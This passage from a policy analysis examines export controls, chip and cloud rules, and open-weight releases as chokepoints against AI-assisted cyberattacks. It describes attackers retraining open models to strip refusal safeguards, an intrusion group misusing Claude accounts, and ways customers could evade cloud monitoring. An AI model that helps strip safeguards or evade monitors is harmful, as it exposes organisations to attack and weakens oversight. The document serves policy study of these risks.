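The draft rules treat open-weight models more generously than the list of thresholds suggests. They would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. The ministry promises automatic approval for new open releases that need a licence. According to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, exports could then proceed as soon as the developer registers them.

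Together, these provisions give officials one chance to block an open-weight model, just before its first release, and officials have said they will normally approve the release. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks it is still unclear how the fast approval would work. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, also cites his view that the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

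One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since October 16, anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list has had to register the export beforehand, and exports already under way must be registered too. The requirement covers sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad and transfers of control to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions and thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be a reference to open release.

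Registration does not seem to have delayed the first companies to register. On October 22 a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in reassuring the industry, and two quick approvals don't show how officials would treat a model with much stronger offensive capabilities.

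The public comment period closed on November 15, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a law firm note dated December 1, says the final scope is still to come. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, also describes the additions as a proposal. Until the government finishes the catalogue, exporters have to register but don't need the new licences.

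### Withheld weights and weakened models

Some Chinese developers changed their releases without waiting for the final rules. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg in November 2026, describe what four of them did:

- Alibaba introduced the latest version of its main Qwen model without publishing the weights.
- Tencent reduced the offensive cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November.
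- Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

The draft probably influenced the first three, but it can't explain Z.AI's decision, which came two months earlier. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its weights private, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for hosted access. If automatic approval works as the ministry promises, the draft did not require Alibaba to hold anything back. Some developers may simply have become more worried about the risks. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a November event that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm.

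These changes can slow improvement in open-weight models, but they can't make existing ones worse. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in the summer still has it, so a weaker successor doesn't reduce what an attacker can do. The pipeline arithmetic uses the best open-weight supplier ever published for each step, so the success rate at that step can't fall.

### Whether removed skills stay removed

A developer can make a model less useful to attackers by training it to refuse their requests, but the model keeps the underlying skill, and someone with the weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. IT-Online's *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (2026) summarises a forecast by Kaspersky that attackers will increasingly remove the safeguards from open models and run them on consumer hardware. Kaspersky concludes that controls operated by model providers will have little effect on attackers.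 This is a vendor's prediction, not an experimental result, though having the weights does make it possible to remove the safeguards.

Leaving material about attacks out of the training data should last longer, because the model then has less skill for a user to recover. The user would have to teach it what it had missed, which takes suitable examples, computing power and some expertise. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that omitting this material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect", and that no current method eliminates the risk.

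How well this works probably depends on the step. A model that is good at repairing ordinary programs has already learned much of what it needs to recognise a flaw, so a developer would struggle to remove detection without making the model worse at programming. Exploit construction is more specialised and may be easier to leave out. Even then, a scaffold can supply some of the missing knowledge, as AISLE's scanner did for detection by putting worked examples of common errors in its prompts.

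Retraining also only has to succeed once. Suppose restoring the missing skills costs $50,000, an invented figure. That would deter most criminals, but if one group pays for it and publishes the result, and 500 others download it, the cost is about $100 per user. The barrier would then protect the public only until someone with the money and skill chose to share a retrained model.

Before giving developers credit for removing a skill, a regulator could have testers try to restore it within a stated budget, then measure the model again. Ding and Anderson don't report how far the offensive abilities of Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro fell, either as released or after retraining.

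### How far open-weight models lag behind

The time an American restriction can gain depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI put this lag at about four months in May 2026. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks, and some later claims go as high as nine.

These figures may be consistent, because the lag grows between releases. If a developer publishes a model every six months, and each is four months behind the best closed model on the day it appears, the developer's latest model will be ten months behind just before the next release and seven months behind on average. Releases by other developers in between would keep the lag shorter.

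The lag also differs between the steps of an attack. Cheap open-weight models could already detect some of the simple flaws that Anthropic publicised in April, so detection of those flaws hardly lagged. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 flaws, but Kimi K3 still couldn't exploit any in July, so the lag at that step was at least three months and had not yet ended. On AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed three. A regulator who counts the first success would put that lag at about three months, but one who wants equal reliability would say it had not yet ended.

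An average lag of four months could therefore be correct but still be the wrong figure to use for a restriction that mainly affects exploit construction. Measuring the lag at that step directly would be better, but nobody can do so until an open-weight model catches up there.

The lag may grow. The Business Times reports that Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. New American chip rules threaten Moonshot's access to computing power overseas, and the company expects the gap between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses that access.

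In the release example, a twelve-month interval would raise the average lag from seven months to ten. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the measures against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the limits on computing to affect the next generation more (quoted in VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

### What the delay buys

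Extra months are useful if defenders spend them repairing flaws. Suppose that half of the remaining exposed flaws disappear every h months, because maintainers fix them and users install the fixes. After a lag of t months, the share still exposed is

0.5^(t/h).

The table uses two invented rates. Three months might describe a company with a good security team, and twelve months might describe a small organisation that rarely updates its software.

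| Lag | Still exposed if half are patched every 3 months | Still exposed if half are patched every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 79% |
| 7 months | 20% | 67% |
| 9 months | 13% | 59% |

The first organisation is still exposed to 40% of its flaws at Epoch AI's estimate and 20% at the top of AISI's range. The second is still exposed to most of its flaws even after nine months. A restriction on the top tier may therefore do the least for the hospitals and local utilities that most need protection, unless somebody also helps them install updates.

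Faster patching can also make up for a shorter lag. If the first organisation could patch half its remaining flaws every two months instead of every three, a four-month lag would leave 25% exposed. At its original rate, it would need six months to reach 25%.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people working on AI policy in Washington how large a lead over China the United States needed before it could slow its own AI development. They kept telling her it needed a larger one, but nobody could say how large. The same formula gives a partial answer, because it can be used to calculate the lead needed for patching alone. Reducing the exposed share to 10% takes about ten months if half the remaining flaws are patched every three months, and about 40 months if patching half takes a year. The formula won't settle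 the broader debate, in which Qian argues that fear of China's progress matters more than the measured gap.

The calculation favors the restriction in two ways. It assumes a fixed number of flaws, whereas Kaspersky expects the growing volume of AI-written code to keep introducing new ones. It also assumes that defenders can find their flaws during the delay, which is easier with the withheld model. During the June suspension, Glasswing's members did not have Mythos 5, while developers of open-weight models could keep catching up.

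The table also applies only to attacks that need a capability the open-weight models lack. An attacker who breaks in with an old password, or exploits a flaw that an open-weight model can already handle, gains nothing from waiting for a better model.

### Whether to restrict open weights

If published models limit what a restriction on closed models can achieve, a government might want to restrict publication as well. The main argument for doing so is that a government can't recall a dangerous model once it is published, while delaying a harmless one by three months only postpones its release.

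The developers are also few and easy to find, since only a handful of companies can train a model near the frontier. Once a model is published, the people who might misuse it could be anywhere, so the decision to publish is the last point at which a government can deal with only a few companies.

But defenders use open-weight models too. Shivam describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM, CrowdStrike and others. Its members argue that security teams need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. Such models help them investigate incidents without depending on a company that may cut them off. Shivam points out that Nvidia makes money when more people run their own models, but foreign customers had just learned from the June order that they could lose access to a hosted model in an afternoon.

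The defenders' argument supports having good open-weight models more persuasively than it supports publishing every new one immediately. A security team that wants to scan its own code privately can do a lot with the models already available. The argument for delay is also much stronger for exploit construction than for detecting plain flaws, because published models can already detect those.

This suggests a narrower policy than either side usually proposes. A developer whose model makes a clear advance in building exploits could first offer it as a hosted service, use it to find and report flaws, and publish the weights some months later. Z.AI did part of this when it warned organisations before releasing GLM-5.3. Warning organisations first has an advantage over weakening the model, because the flaws they fix stay fixed even if users later modify the weights.

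A delay would work only if every capable developer waited. Attackers can use whichever open-weight model is best, so one company that publishes early ends the delay. If Chinese companies hold back, others may take their place. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral AI, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab are helping to develop frontier open models. The Chinese catalogue would not apply to models developed outside China.

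## Chips and cloud hosting as control points

Every developer near the frontier, wherever it is based, needs thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies make them. A government that could withhold the chips could impose a delay without every developer's agreement. This is the main reason AI policy writers so often call hardware the best point of control.

### Four properties of controllable hardware

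Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard version of the argument. They name four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

- Detectability: large clusters of chips need big buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
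- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Anyone with a copy of some data or an algorithm can copy it again for almost nothing.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is.
- A concentrated supply chain: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

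Chips also fit Fishman's tests for a chokepoint well. A few companies in the United States and friendly countries dominate the supply. Like refined rare earths, and unlike masks, chips are hard to replace quickly, since ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, on the same four properties.

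| Property | Chips | Trained models | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | high | low | low | medium |
| Excludability | high | medium | low | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | low | medium | low |
| Supply concentration | high | high | medium | medium |

Trained models are rated "medium" for how easily people can be excluded from using them. This rating averages hosted models such as Fable 5, which Anthropic could withdraw, and published models such as Kimi K3, which nobody can withdraw.

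The comparison does not include scaffolds, but they most resemble algorithms and are probably even worse control points. Copies of ARTEX remained after its developer withdrew it, and researchers could find only those with exposed control panels. Scaffolds also have no standard unit of strength, and any competent programmer can write a scaffold.

"Talent" in the table means people who build AI systems, but the same difficulties apply to people who build exploits. A government can refuse someone a visa, but civil liberties rightly limit what else it can do, and it has no reliable measure of how skilled a person is. It has even less control over specialists who work for a rival state.

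Chips therefore come out clearly ahead on the four properties, but these only show that a government can control chips. A chokepoint must also be necessary for every workable route to the outcome. Every step that an AI model performs needs some kind of computer, but a government can realistically ration only large numbers of specialised chips, and many steps of an attack need very few.

### The rule of November 2026

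American export rules already required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance from May 31 confirming that this requirement covers their subsidiaries in other countries. The rules were less clear about whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department released an interim final rule to settle that question, and it took effect three days later.

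National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) identifies three routes to computing power that the rule is meant to close:

- renting time on chips in data centres outside China
- diverting chips to China through third countries
- designing chips in China and having a foreign factory make them

For the first route, the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip seller must obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data centre won't supply them, the law presumes the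 seller knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The rule addresses diversion by requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American companies there are exempt if the supplier reports them monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exemption. For the third route, the rule makes it harder for foreign factories to treat Chinese-designed chips as exempt.

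The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or 758 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Using the power consumption that Sastry and colleagues give, those chips would draw about one megawatt, so they would be hard to spot from outside a large data centre. Enforcement will depend mostly on paperwork, because clusters this size are harder to see than the very largest ones.

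The rule also has a large gap in that it does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States, because those chips have not left the country. It is a licensing system, not a ban, and Commerce will judge applications case by case. Commerce has done the same since January for direct sales to China of some chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. How much computing power Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences Commerce grants.

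The rule's legal basis is uncertain for much the same reason as that of the June order against Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from Commerce's earlier advice on cloud computing. Commerce had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this power, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. The government's position is stronger than in June in one respect, because the rule concerns physical chips that were actually exported.

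Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's aim of making it harder for companies from these countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, or "Super Intelligence", is the administration's term for advanced AI). An attacker's pipeline may need computing power for more than training.

### Training, scanning and reading one function

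Training a frontier model, scanning a large codebase and running a small model on code someone has already selected all use the same kind of chip, but a rough calculation shows that they need vastly different amounts of computing.

We assume a frontier training run takes 10^26 operations, the figure in China's draft export rules. Scanning the FreeBSD kernel, which has 7.5 million lines of code, would take 375 million tokens, assuming ten tokens a line and a scaffold that passes each line through the model five times. Analyzing a selected function would take 400,000 tokens, assuming the function is 2,000 tokens long, the answer is the same length and the analysis is repeated for 100 runs.

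Suppose the attacker uses GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens when Fort tested it. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Assume it reaches 40% of that speed in training and 10% when running a model.

| Use | Operations | Time on one H100 | Cost at the token price |
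|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10^26 | about 8,000 years | |
| Scanning the kernel | 2.7 × 10^18 | under 8 hours | $41 |
| 100 runs on one function | 2.9 × 10^15 | about 30 seconds | 4 cents |

One frontier training run uses as much computing power as about 37 million scans of the kernel. Even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, a training run would still use as much as millions of scans. The scanning estimate is also consistent with what AISLE spent, which was less than $100 for all its work on the weekend of its kernel scan, though it used a different model.

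A more thorough scan costs far more. At the average price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, the same 375 million tokens would cost about $320. A scan of every file as thorough as Vidoc's could cost about $1 million. A hobbyist can therefore afford some large-scale scans, but others need a substantial budget. Rationing chips could hinder only the expensive scans, though these may be the ones that find subtle flaws.

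The way the rule counts chips also makes it more likely to cover training than scanning. It adds up the capacity of linked data centres that work as one pool. Training a model normally requires such a pool because the chips constantly exchange results. Scanning divides into thousands of independent jobs, so someone could spread it over several unconnected data centres, each of which might stay below the threshold.

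### New models and existing copies

The threshold is low enough to seriously hinder frontier training. Running 10^26 operations on 758 H100s at 40% of their rated speed would take more than ten years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest released Chinese model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which would still take about two years on the same chips. Moonshot has warned of longer gaps between its releases, which suggests that Chinese developers depend on rented chips abroad.

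But the same 758 chips could train a new model the size of GPT-OSS-20b on ten trillion tokens (an invented but plausible amount) in just over a week. Retraining an existing model can take even less compute. Training DeepSeek R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, on another billion tokens would take 100 H100s about an hour and a half. Some retraining methods need much more compute, but removing a published model's safeguards or teaching it to build exploits doesn't require a frontier-sized cluster.

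Running a copy of a model takes even less hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. They conclude that controlling computing power works less well against small deployments, especially once the weights are public, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls to protect privacy. So even the main advocates of hardware controls don't propose them at the scale many attackers would use.

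Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint even for training. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. DeepSeek, for example, built competitive models despite the controls. Better methods for running a model can also make up for its smaller size. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought a small Qwen model level with OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

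This is a good argument against relying on chip controls alone, but Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. More efficient methods also help developers who have plenty of chips, so the gap between them and developers with fewer chips won't necessarily close. Smuggling matters most for smaller uses, since a few dozen diverted chips can run a capable model, while a frontier training run needs thousands in one place.

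Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) take hardware control much further in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which examines what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work altogether. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They distinguish restrictions on training, retraining and running models. If a dangerous model already exists, they write, restrictions on training matter less and governments must concentrate on how people run it.

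Barnett and colleagues rate tracking chip shipments as technically ready, but give monitoring or restricting consumer computers their lowest rating. They hope consumer computers could be exempt even from a global halt, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work comes to need very little computing power. Both conditions may already hold for detecting plain flaws in selected code.

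Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The comparison of computing uses suggests that the strongest candidate is the large cluster needed to train the next frontier model, since controlling it can delay the arrival of a new supplier. Large-scale hosting is a weaker candidate because an attacker can often manage with less computing power, and the published weights are not a candidate.

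The November rule partly follows this logic. It tightens chip controls and removes a control on the weights of advanced closed models. That control was part of a Biden-era rule that Commerce had already said it would not enforce. But chip controls make it harder for a rival to train its own model, while a control on closed weights, if enforced, would restrict the transfer of an existing one.

### What a cloud company could notice

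Many users of open-weight models don't run them on their own machines. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026, Chinese models, many of them downloadable, handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests to different models. When a company other than the developer hosts such a model, the host may be the only company that can see what users ask the model to do. Cloud companies could therefore take over some of the monitoring that Anthropic did when it caught GTG-1002.

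Goemans and colleagues examine three ways they might do so.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | who is renting the computers | conflicts with privacy rules |
| Content monitoring | requests or outputs that suggest misuse | privacy, cost, and little visibility when customers run their own software |
| Usage monitoring | unusually heavy use of a model | an attack may not look unusual |

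Customer checks are the most familiar method, because banks do them routinely. Goemans and colleagues report that critics have called them incompatible with privacy regimes. The chip rule will now push foreign data centres to do some of these checks, because their suppliers must ask for the results. But the rule focuses mainly on who owns a customer, and ownership is weak evidence of what the customer is doing. A criminal from an unrestricted country would pass, and one from a restricted country might rent through a reseller, as users in China already do to reach Claude.

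Content monitoring targets misuse more directly. If the cloud company runs the model for its customers, an automated system could keep and inspect specific logs only when there are strong signs of a particular kind of harm. Customers who rent bare hardware and install their own model are harder to monitor. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring them might require advances in confidential computing, which processes data without revealing it to the machine's owner. Such a system might one day report misuse without exposing the customer's other data. They question whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable even then.

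Cyberattacks pose a further difficulty because a company scanning its own code and a thief scanning a copy of it may make identical requests.

Monitoring how much computing power customers use doesn't require reading their data. It could work for tasks that are easy to misuse and benefit from large amounts of computing power, such as searching for software flaws, an example Goemans and colleagues give. They are uncertain whether such use would stand out. By the estimate above, the cheap kernel scan keeps one chip busy for less than eight hours, which no cloud company would find unusual. A million-dollar scan would be more noticeable, but any large customer's ordinary work would be too.

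The methods are more promising together. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of them attackers. A check for unusual usage flags half the attackers and 1% of everyone else, or 50 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. If a content check then flags 80% of those attackers and 1% of those innocent customers, 40 attackers remain among about 100 innocent customers, few enough for people to investigate. These figures are invented and assume that the two signals are independent. In practice, security companies would often trigger both, so investigators would also need to know which customers have a legitimate reason for the work. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining all three methods in this way.

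They also stress that nobody has yet studied in depth whether any of this is feasible. Cloud companies would have to cooperate. Otherwise, a customer banned by one could move to another, and the companies that monitored would bear costs their competitors avoided. Contracts that promise confidentiality might also have to change.

Cloud companies may be more useful after an attack than before it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if investigators can trace harmful output to a model, the company hosting it could shut it down and help identify the customer, much as web hosts take down sites that sell illegal drugs. This would require less routine surveillance, because investigators would start from a known incident. It would not have worked against the attackers Kaspersky found using a model on a server they controlled, unless they were renting that server.

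## What the cases show a chokepoint analysis must establish

A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks could ration chips, withhold a model tier, license open-weight releases or ask cloud companies to watch their customers. To choose among these options, it has to compare them on the same terms, as the table does for the seven cases. Some of the burdens in the last column are still to come, since China's rules are only a draft.

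| Case | Step at issue | Component targeted | Best substitute | Who could enforce control | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE's single-function tests | detection | Mythos Preview | open-weight models such as GPT-OSS-120b | Anthropic, over its own model only | defenders outside Project Glasswing |
| Whole-codebase and network tests | scanning, exploit construction, chaining | Mythos Preview | cheap models for scanning, skilled people for exploits, GPT-5.5 for long network attacks | Anthropic, over its own model only | defenders outside Project Glasswing |
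| GTG-1002 | most of an intrusion | the attackers' Claude accounts | another model, or more staff | Anthropic | organisations breached before the bans |
| June export order | detection and one exploit demonstration | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | other models for what Amazon showed, unknown for harder work | Commerce Department, through Anthropic | every user of both models |
| Executive Order 14409 | whatever the classified test measures | closed models above a secret threshold | open-weight models | NSA, if developers cooperate | developers, and customers who wait |
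| China's draft rules | several, from finding flaws to writing malicious code | new exports of models, agents and attack tools | models already published or developed elsewhere | China's Commerce Ministry, before first release | Chinese developers and foreign partners |
| Chips and cloud hosting | training, and the largest scans | advanced chips and rented computing power | existing models on a few chips | Commerce Department, chip sellers, data centres | Chinese developers, chip sellers, data centres |

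In every case, another supplier could already do part of the work, and control did not extend to the outcome. Anthropic could act only on its own servers, and China's Commerce Ministry can act only on models that nobody has published yet.

The measures differed more in how much they affected legitimate users. Banning GTG-1002's accounts had almost no effect on legitimate customers, because Anthropic acted against particular users. The June order took two products away from everybody. The chip rule mainly affects companies that want to train models and may never attack anyone.

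The seven cases contain good evidence about capability and enforcement, but hardly any about how enforcement affected capability. AISLE, Semgrep, Vidoc Security and AISI measured what models could do, but had no power to withhold anything. The governments had that power but published almost no measurements. Anthropic's substitution test is the main exception, and it covered a single bypass.

### Seven things to find out

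A regulator needs to answer the questions below before choosing a target. Each comes from a case where somebody lacked the answer or where the answer changed what a control could achieve.

1. Which outcome should the control prevent, and who would be causing it? Vapor Panda's operator read Greek officials' email with keys from an old directory, so a rule aimed at new browser exploits would have been irrelevant. The attacker matters as much, since Mythos Preview adds far more for people with no security training than for a state that employs specialists.

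2. What are all the routes to that outcome, including people and ordinary tools? GTG-1002 relied on free network scanners and password crackers, and its operators could have hired more staff. An analysis that lists only AI models will find chokepoints that don't exist.

3. How much does the target add to the whole pipeline? AISLE's tests suggested that the top tier hardly mattered, and the exploit benchmarks suggested that it mattered a great deal. Both could be right, because each measured one or two steps. As the multiplication example showed, nearly all the effect of a restriction can come from steps that a given test leaves out.

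4. How soon will a substitute arrive, and who will control it? On May 13, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable and that OpenAI's model was generally available. Cheng and colleagues forecast later that month that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available in six to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027. But GPT-5.5 is a hosted model from an American company, so the same government could restrict it too. An open-weight substitute would end the control for good, and in July Kimi K3 still could not build a full exploit on ExploitBench.

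5. Can the holder keep people out, and notice when they get round the barrier? Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so an order against foreigners shut out Americans as well. It could close GTG-1002's accounts, but it couldn't see whether the group had moved to another model.

6. What do defenders lose? Glasswing members went without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks in June. Nobody has published a count of the flaws they would have found or fixed in that time, so nobody can say whether the suspension made software safer on balance.

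7. What evidence would end the control? Lutnick's published letters set no such test, and Anthropic got its models back after negotiations that outsiders could not follow. China's top-ten condition does better here, because a model drops out of the ranking as others overtake it.

The fourth question requires testing more than the newest substitute, because an older one may perform better. In Semgrep's August comparison, GLM-5.3 found 11.7% of the flaws at $5.70 a run, while the older GLM-5.2 found 16.0% at $4.29. An analyst who tested only Z.AI's latest open-weight release would have underestimated what attackers could use.

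### What an attack costs at each stage

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer the most developed method for comparing the parts of an attack. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks to see which stages AI makes cheaper. They borrow the idea from inflation statistics, which track the price of a fixed basket of goods.

The choice of basket drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Many of these were requests for help with one small task, such as researching a known flaw or getting a script to work, so the total is not a count of attacks. The records seem to come largely from use of Google's Gemini models, so an attacker who ran a downloaded model on their own computer would not appear in them.

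Rodriguez and colleagues combined these records with databases of past incidents and settled on seven patterns:

- phishing, or tricking people with deceptive messages
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which alters a database query
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's makers don't know about
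- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

They picked patterns that are common, that do serious damage and that AI seems likely to help with.

For the bottleneck analysis, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage of an attack, they gave the days of work and the money that a median Google security expert would need without AI tools. A second expert either made a separate estimate or commented on the first. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

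| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the attack tools) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

These shares roughly limit how much cheaper tools can help an expert. If AI made weaponisation free, the average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks (1 / 0.64). Making reconnaissance free as well would raise that to about 2.2 times. An expert who loses access to the best model for building exploits can therefore still carry out attacks, but at a higher cost.

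The ceiling doesn't apply to an attacker who can't do the stage at all. A novice without help can't complete weaponisation at any realistic cost, so a model that provides that capability changes what the novice can achieve, not only what it costs. The expert panel assumed a skilled attacker, so the bottlenecks it identified may not be the right ones for less skilled attackers.

The estimates are also rough. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made an estimate, and a second commented on it. A single case can also change an average a lot. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

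Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It did best at staying hidden (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (6.25%, or one in 16). They judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That judgement of an early 2025 model is long out of date, but the method still works with newer models. Their criticism that most tests neglect stealth also still applies to The Last Ones, where no defenders were watching.

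The framework is good at showing which stages take the most resources and where defenders could make an attack harder, but it does not test whether anyone can enforce a control. Weaponisation could take 36% of an attack's resources regardless of how many companies supply the tools. The estimates also leave out jurisdiction, published copies and evasion. The method was designed for defenders, who can strengthen their own networks without a supplier's permission, so these omissions are not a flaw. A regulator could use the framework to list candidate stages for control, but would then have to investigate each stage's suppliers separately.

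### How developers set their own thresholds

AI companies face a version of the regulator's problem when they decide which models need extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members of this industry body make that decision. The table paraphrases the main cyber thresholds in force in January 2026.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if |
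|---|---|
| Amazon | it gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | it significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | it can take over a well-protected company network automatically, or find and exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders fix them |
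| Microsoft ("high" level) | it meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | it removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably protected targets |

The Forum finds that most of these thresholds draw on two ideas, that a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and that it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The companies mostly set thresholds for capability because the alternatives have larger drawbacks. Training computation is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. The probability of serious harm is the right quantity to use, but it is very hard to estimate.

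Developers can use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. Governments mostly can't use them to judge whether withholding a model would prevent anything, because a model can cross them even when equally capable rivals are on sale. Amazon comes closest to measuring marginal uplift because it compares the model with public research and tools, but it's unclear from the summary whether a competitor's hosted model counts as a public tool.

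The Forum's advice on testing is more useful for this purpose. It recommends bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model performs certain difficult tasks "significantly better than other available baseline resources". The tasks are planning attacks, discovering new exploits, developing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system and attacking a well-protected target autonomously. These assessments measure marginal uplift at each step if the baseline includes the best open-weight models in a good scaffold, but not if the baseline is a search engine.

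The Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what "significant" uplift means, and that nobody knows which combination of test results should count as crossing a threshold. Most of the frameworks also barely cover highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum thinks these may be able to do the greatest harm. A company could therefore apply its threshold perfectly without assessing the risk from a group like GTG-1002.

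It also leaves open whether to count help to one attacker or to a whole population. To use invented figures, if a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and 10,000 novices try, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 10 to 100, although almost every novice still fails. A test of one novice at a time would show a change of only 0.9 percentage points. This suggests that a threshold should specify how many people it applies to.

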